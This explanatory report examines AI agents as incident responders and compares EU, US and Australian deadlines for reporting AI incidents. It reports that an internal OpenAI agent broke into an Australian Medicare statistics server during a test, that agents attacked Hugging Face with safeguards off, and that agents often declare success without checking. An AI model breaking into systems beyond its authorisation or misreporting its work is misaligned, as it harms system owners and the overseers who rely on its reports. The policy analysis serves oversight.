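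Agents can also reach a correct answer through poor reasoning. In Fang and colleagues' test, agents named at least one true cause in 76.0% of cases but connected it to the symptoms by a verified path in only 61.5%, so about one in five correct identifications lacked proper support. *Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 investigations and found the same weakness. In one failed run, an agent reached the faulty service but did not read its measurements, then went back and blamed the service showing the symptoms. *DataTrace* (2026) cites similar evidence about coding agents, which reached the repair through a chaotic or unverified process in 0.5 to 23.2% of the runs that passed the tests, depending on the model.

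An engineer who knows only the name of a faulty component may not know how to repair it, and an agent that guessed correctly once may not do so again. With the cheaper model GPT-6 Luna, Codex was right in 62%, 69% and 76% of the same 90 cases on three attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol was much more consistent. A company could run each diagnosis twice and call an engineer if the answers differ, although both runs can give the same wrong answer.

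Agents that investigate longer do not reliably diagnose failures better. In Artificial Analysis' May results, GPT-5.5 took 31 steps on average and scored 46%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview took 83 and scored 30%. Checking the evidence seems more useful. Lu and colleagues added two checks, one on whether the evidence supported the agent's claims and one on its conclusion, and accuracy rose by between 3.5 and 35.1 percentage points. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, which ran six models through 48,000 simulated failures, identified reasoning errors that predict whether the final answer will be right. Software might be able to detect these errors and flag a doubtful diagnosis before anyone acts on it.

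### Reading old incident reports at Zalando

The online fashion retailer Zalando used language models to study thousands of written incident reports and find out why its databases and other storage systems kept failing. A person needs 15 to 20 minutes to read one report properly, so 3,000 reports would take at least 750 hours. *Dead Ends or Data Goldmines?* (Kolesnikov, 2025) describes how the models summarized each report, picked out those in which a particular storage system had played a part, and looked for patterns over two years.

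The work showed that incidents involving one storage service usually came from configuration mistakes, so Zalando began checking configuration changes automatically. Kolesnikov credits these checks with preventing 25% of later incidents across all the databases and storage systems.

Early versions, which used small models, invented facts in up to 40% of cases. One described a database failure that had never happened, because the database's name appeared in the title of a linked document. Better instructions brought the rate below 15%, and a larger model made such inventions negligible. But in about 10% of cases, even the larger model still blamed a technology that the report only mentioned. Staff at first checked every result and later a random 10 to 20%, and they still edit the final report. (METR's AI analysts also made errors that people were slow to notice.)

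An error rate of 10% can badly distort a count of causes. Imagine that 500 reports mention a database that caused only 25 of the incidents. If the model wrongly blames the database in 10% of the other 475, it adds about 48 false cases to the 25 real ones, so almost two-thirds of the apparent database failures are false. At Zalando, people had time to catch such errors before anyone spent money on the result, but an agent responding to an alarm at night might make the same kind of mistake and act on it within minutes.

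### When the responder makes things worse

*Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Lorin Hochstein, 2026) responds to Tane. Hochstein expects some teams to adopt the proposal and their agents to fix many problems, but he worries about incidents the agents can't fix.

Hochstein treats an on-call AI agent as a control system, which, like an autopilot, acts on another system to keep it working properly. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity makes it harder for people to predict, and AI agents may be the most complex software anyone has built. In the incident he fears, agents try to repair a difficult fault and make it worse, and engineers join only after several failed attempts. The engineers then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents have changed, possibly while the agents are still making changes.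 Amazon's load balancers, which are much simpler than AI agents, did something similar during the 2025 outage when they removed healthy servers.

Hochstein's prediction rests mainly on the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack. Those agents were taking a hacking test with some safeguards switched off, so they are an imperfect guide to an agent that restarts servers. The tests of diagnosis give his view better support. Tane's proposal works only if an agent can tell when it is stuck, because an agent that wrongly concludes it has fixed the problem has no reason to page anyone. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, studied 310 runs by three models and found that the strongest predictor of failure was an agent declaring success without properly checking.

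Sebin and colleagues recommend that separate software check for evidence, such as a cleared alarm, before it lets an agent finish. A company could also allow an agent one repair attempt before it has to page an engineer, and give that engineer a single switch that removes all the agents' permissions. These measures would shorten Hochstein's incident but would not prevent a first action that does serious damage.

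### Harder cases and less practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a more general argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the others, often the hardest ones, to people. Operators who rarely do the work by hand can then lose the skill and detailed knowledge they need to take over when the automation fails.

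Suppose six engineers share 60 alarms a month, or ten each. If an agent handles 57 of them alone, each engineer deals with one every two months, usually one the agent couldn't resolve. The engineer may also know less about the system, because agents now write much of its code.

Bainbridge's objection is weaker for trivial alarms, because an engineer learns little from dismissing the same false alarm every night. Ordinary failures that take some thought teach engineers more about how the system behaves. A company could leave some of these failures to engineers or hold regular drills, but either would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

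Asking an engineer to approve each action does not fully solve the problem, because someone who has approved 50 correct diagnoses may approve the next one at 3 a.m. without checking the evidence. Kiro's engineer gave a decision in one sentence, which was efficient if the engineer understood the diagnosis, but we can't tell that from the length of the reply.

### Failures too fast for people

Some failures are too fast for people to handle, which is the usual reply to Hochstein and Bainbridge, but many of those are too fast for an agent as well. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $139 million by the time an agent that took as long as Kiro's finished its diagnosis. One of the quicker accurate set-ups in Bi and colleagues' test took 45 seconds, in which Knight would have lost almost $8 million. A fixed limit on positions could have stopped the trading in under a second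 without diagnosing anything.

Agents can help more when harm builds up over minutes or hours and the evidence is scattered. In July 2026, OpenAI's responders began stopping the test more than five and a half hours after the alert that started their full response. An agent that connected the alert to the test within 15 minutes could have saved most of that time if someone had acted on its finding. But a faster diagnosis would not have changed the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

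Tane's stronger argument is that as agents write more code, companies change their systems more often and have more failures to investigate, and they may not have enough engineers to look at them all. Even a fairly unreliable diagnosis can be useful for an alarm that nobody would otherwise examine, as long as the agent can only read data and propose actions.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

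Companies could compare agents with engineers by assigning alarms at random, sending some to an agent first and others to an engineer. If a company instead sent its easiest alarms to the agent, the agent would look better than it is. For each alarm, the company would record how long the responder took to contain the failure, how much harm customers suffered, whether the problem came back and whether the responder made it worse. Handling some of the alarms would also keep the engineers in practice.

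Such a trial could measure ordinary performance within a few months but would probably miss the rare disaster that Hochstein predicts. If agents seriously worsen one incident in 1,000 and a company has 240 incidents a year, it has about a 21% chance of seeing at least one case in the first year. Companies would need to pool their results and include the incidents their agents caused, which vendors have little incentive to publish.

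A company could test Bainbridge's claim by switching the agents off and staging a realistic failure. It would compare engineers who had relied on agents for a year with others who had answered alarms themselves. If the first group took much longer to restore service, the company could weigh the hours its agents saved in ordinary incidents against the extra hours it would lose in a severe one.

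## Legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents

People outside a company usually learn of a failure only when the company tells them, however quickly its engineers or AI agents diagnose it. Laws in the European Union and the United States set deadlines for reporting failures, from four hours for some failures at banks to 15 days for some failures of AI systems. Most of these deadlines run from when the company learns of the incident, so if nobody notices a failure for months, the company can leave it unreported for that long without missing a deadline.

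### Rules for AI in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first falls on companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a public benefit. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, an official copy of the law as amended in July 2026, they must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happen. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes one of four outcomes:

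- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The company must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident, or probably did. It has at most 15 days from becoming aware of the incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident disrupted infrastructure or was a "widespread infringement". Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) quotes the definition of that term, which covers breaches of law that affect several EU countries and have harmed, or are likely to harm, the collective interests of individuals. A fault that slightly wrongs thousands of people in several EU countries could therefore have a shorter deadline than one that kills somebody.

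Article 73 also protects evidence. Until a company has told the authorities, its investigators may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This gives the company a reason to report early, since engineers usually want to change a faulty system quickly. The restriction applies to investigations, so it probably doesn't stop anyone from switching the system off.

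Companies are unlikely to owe incident reports under Article 73 of the AI Act before December 2027. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the duties for those systems have been postponed. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. But an omnibus law amending the AI Act entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026).

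The second duty falls on companies with the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk. These companies must report to the Commission's AI Office, and the law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidance does not cover this duty. The Act requires the reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, allows two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The Commission has also published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

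California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues list the four events that count as critical safety incidents. Three require actual harm, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

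New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report, and the governor's office described that period as starting when a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

### Faster rules for banks and essential services

Two older EU laws have much shorter deadlines. The NIS2 Directive covers essential services such as energy, transport and health, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. Both require a brief first report and fuller ones later.

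Under NIS2, an organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. Under DORA, a firm must first notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. If the firm takes longer than 24 hours to classify the incident, it still has four hours from the classification to notify.

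| Rule | Who reports | What counts | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems | The four serious outcomes, and widespread infringements | Article 73 requires nothing |
| EU code of practice | Signatories with the most capable models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | The code does not require publication of reports |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
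| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Same definition as SB 53 | Yearly report by a state office |
| NIS2 | Essential and other important services | Severe disruption or loss, or considerable damage to others, including where only possible | Authorities may inform the public |
| DORA | Financial firms | Major failures of computer systems | Anonymised yearly summary |

| Rule | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports | Status in December 2026 |
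|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Awareness | 2, 10 or 15 days | Complete version, if the first was incomplete | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Awareness that the model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Every four weeks, then within 60 days of resolution | In use; the underlying duty has applied since August 2025 |
| SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Optional amendments | In force since January 2026 |
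| RAISE Act | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | – | Begins 1 January 2027 |
| NIS2 | Awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a month later | In force through national laws |
| DORA | Classification, and awareness | 4 hours and 24 hours | 72 hours later, then a month later | In force since January 2025 |

An AI failure at a power company could fall under both NIS2 and Article 73. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft guidance would avoid most duplicate reporting by limiting Article 73 reports in such sectors to violations of fundamental rights. Article 73 itself sets the same limit for AI in medical devices, which have their own reporting rules.

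### When the clock starts

A legal reporting deadline can run from the event, from when the company becomes aware of it, or from when the company classifies it as serious enough to report. Suppose a bank's software begins miscalculating interest at 9 a.m. on Monday. Staff notice at 9 a.m. on Wednesday, and managers classify the incident as major at 9 a.m. on Friday. A 24-hour limit would expire on Tuesday if it ran from the event, on Thursday from awareness, and on Saturday from classification.

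If the bank uses all the time it has, the delay under an awareness clock is:

delay from event to report = time to detect + time allowed by law

The law controls only the second part. A deadline that runs from classification adds the time managers spend deciding how to classify the incident, which gives them a reason to put off the decision. DORA's normal 24-hour limit reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because a later classification still means a later deadline.

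"Awareness" is also hard to define when software does most of the monitoring. Knight Capital's systems emailed staff about the fault before the market opened, but staff generally did not read the messages. If an AI monitor flags a break-in on Monday and an employee first reads the alert on Friday, the company could claim that it became aware on Friday. Counting the deadline from every automated alert would be unworkable, since most alerts may be false. A law could instead count it from any alert that the company's own rules classify as severe, unless staff have shown the alert to be false.

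### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during a test in which it was researching public spending on medicine. The website belongs to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament on 23 November.

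The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then found a way to run commands on the Medicare site's server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Australia (18 June UTC).

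OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of old agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. It had documented the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on AI.

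The following table applies several reporting deadlines to these dates, using 12 August as the day OpenAI became aware, though the real date could have been earlier.

| Hypothetical deadline | First report due | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours from the event | 20 June | 1 |
| 15 days from the event | 4 July | 15 |
| 24 hours from awareness, as in NIS2 | 13 August | 55 |
| 5 days from awareness, as in the EU code for cybersecurity breaches | 17 August | 59 |
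| 15 days from awareness, as in Article 73 | 27 August | 69 |
| 4 hours from classification, as in DORA | Depends on when OpenAI classified the incident | – |
| No deadline: OpenAI's actual email | 10 September | 83 |

The dates only illustrate how the deadlines work, and most of these laws would probably not have covered the break-in. Article 73 concerns systems on the EU market, whereas this was an internal agent in a test. Nobody died or was injured, so the incident does not resemble the harms California lists. A government that wants reports of such cases has to widen the definition of an incident as well as set a deadline.

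Any of the deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident would have brought the report forward by at least two weeks. But even a report sent immediately on discovery would have come 54 days after the break-in. Cutting the limit from 15 days to 24 hours saves 14 days, much less than OpenAI could have saved by finding the incident sooner.

A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident also doesn't make the company look for incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the break-in might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency. OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day to have AI models help review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. A company that never searched its records, or deleted them after 30 days, would have had nothing to report.

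A deadline that starts when an incident occurs would give companies a reason to search for incidents. However, a 15-day limit would have expired 39 days before OpenAI documented the break-in, and a company that has already missed the deadline when it discovers an incident may prefer to keep quiet. It seems better to keep starting the deadline when the company becomes aware of the incident, and to add a separate duty to monitor systems and preserve logs. Regulators could then check how well companies perform that duty. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a Commission reporting template has fields for both the date an incident started and the date it was detected. A regulator could use the two dates to identify companies that regularly take months to notice failures.

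### What Australia plans to require

The Australian government reviewed its handling of the case and published 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026, but not the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, covering misaligned behaviour (roughly, an AI system acting in ways its developers did not intend) and break-ins by AI agents. Another is to explore ways to encourage timely reports of incidents and near misses.

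Ministers described these plans more firmly than the recommendations were worded. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that companies would have to report immediately when their models "go rogue". But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no starting date. The government plans to introduce legislation in 2027, along with a new AI safety regulator. OpenAI told the inquiry it would support mandatory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

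A reporting deadline for companies will achieve little if nobody promptly reads what they send. OpenAI emailed its warning to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, and Services Australia's staff found it 35 and a half hours later in a daily check of the inbox. The news did not reach the prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the officials who coordinate national cybersecurity until nine days after the email. OpenAI chose a poor channel, but the agency could also have had a system that recognised an urgent warning from a major AI company. A law should name a contact point that somebody staffs day and night, as OpenAI now does for its own most severe alerts.

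### The case for an early, incomplete report

The main reason to report quickly is that the recipient may be able to prevent more harm. When Services Australia's staff examined the portal on 14 and 15 September, they confirmed that the vulnerability was real, so it had probably stayed open for more than a month after OpenAI documented it. Other intruders could have used it during that time. The agency did not need to know why the agent had broken in, or everything it had read, to start fixing the vulnerability.

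Staged reports let a company report an incident before it has finished investigating. On 13 August, OpenAI could have sent a few sentences giving the server, the time of the break-in and the method, with a telephone number and a warning that it was still checking what the agent had read. A fuller account could have followed within days and a final one within weeks. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform even with partial information".

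Article 73 explicitly permits an incomplete first report. The UK is also moving towards fast reporting. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in the country's AI rules. A planned cybersecurity law would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

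### Wrong reports and busy responders

Early reports are often wrong. Cruise's first statement about its 2023 crash was wrong about the dragging, although the staff who drafted it believed it. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack also revised some of their conclusions once they had more transcripts. A regulator that acts on a mistaken first report may order the wrong remedy. Article 73 requires authorities to take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified, possibly before the company understands the fault.

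The remedy is to ask for less in the first report and have reporters mark what is uncertain. Sidhu and colleagues describe a proposal under which reporters state whether each date is known, estimated or unknown. They also suggest leaving some questions, such as how many people were harmed, for a later report. Companies may still delay if their lawyers fear that an honest mistake will be used against them. Australia's review therefore raised the possibility of protections like the country's "limited use" rules, which restrict what the government can do with information that companies share about cyber incidents. Such protection should cover honest errors in a first report, but not deliberately leaving out something the company knows, as Cruise did when it omitted the dragging.

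Compliance reporting also draws scarce cybersecurity staff away from responding to incidents, as a review by Australia's Department of Home Affairs conceded, according to the blog geomastery. Suppose four engineers are trying to contain a failure, and one of them spends eight hours on the first report because it must give a root cause. The team loses a quarter of its capacity on the first day. If the report only has to cover what happened, when, whether it is continuing and who to call, a lawyer can complete it after a 15-minute conversation with one engineer.

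The objection therefore applies mainly to long forms, or to many forms for the same incident. It is weak in the Medicare case, because the break-in was over by the time OpenAI found it and a short email would not have delayed any emergency work.

### Too many reports to read

Regulators may be unable to keep up with the number of incident reports. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Someone has to read these reports, even though part of a rise like this may come from better detection or greater willingness to report.

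If a broad definition of "misaligned behaviour" included every time a model found an unintended way to score well in training, AI companies might have to file thousands more reports on problems their researchers fix routinely. A narrower rule could require an individual report only when an agent reaches a system it was not authorised to use, and a periodic count of other incidents. Some advocates want every incident and near miss reported, because harms that look minor individually can be severe in total. A count would preserve much of that information with far less work.

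The case for combining reports is clearest when one fault causes the same error many times. Suppose a regulator has ten employees who each assess 20 reports a day. If a company files a separate report for each of 3,500 wrong decisions caused by one fault, the team needs 17.5 working days to assess them. A single bulk report might take an hour or two, leaving the team free to read about other incidents.

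The EU already allows some grouping of incidents. Under the code of practice, a company can include similar incidents in its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period and it still meets the first one's deadline. DORA counts failures too small to report separately as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, appear to share a root cause and together meet the criteria. For example, if the only criterion were a threshold of 100,000 customers, three failures that each affected a different 40,000 customers would have to be reported as one incident. A similar rule for automated decisions could capture a scheme like Robodebt, in which no single debt looked like a national incident.

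Bulk reports can hide the scale of a problem. Some US medical-device makers' summaries did this by counting many events as one. Each bulk report should therefore state how many errors the company has found, how it counted them, when the first and last occurred, and how many people they affected. Companies should still report each death or serious injury individually.

Companies can also mistakenly group incidents that only look alike. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare site while looking up statistics, and Hugging Face while looking for clues about a grader. A report that combined the two as "unauthorised access during testing" would hide this difference, which matters for preventing a repeat. A company rarely knows the cause on the first day, so it should be able to group incidents provisionally and separate them later.

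A bulk report to a regulator cannot replace a warning to each victim. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents. A regulator could reasonably accept one report with a list that OpenAI updated every week. But Services Australia needed its own warning as soon as OpenAI knew which server was affected, because only the agency could repair the portal.
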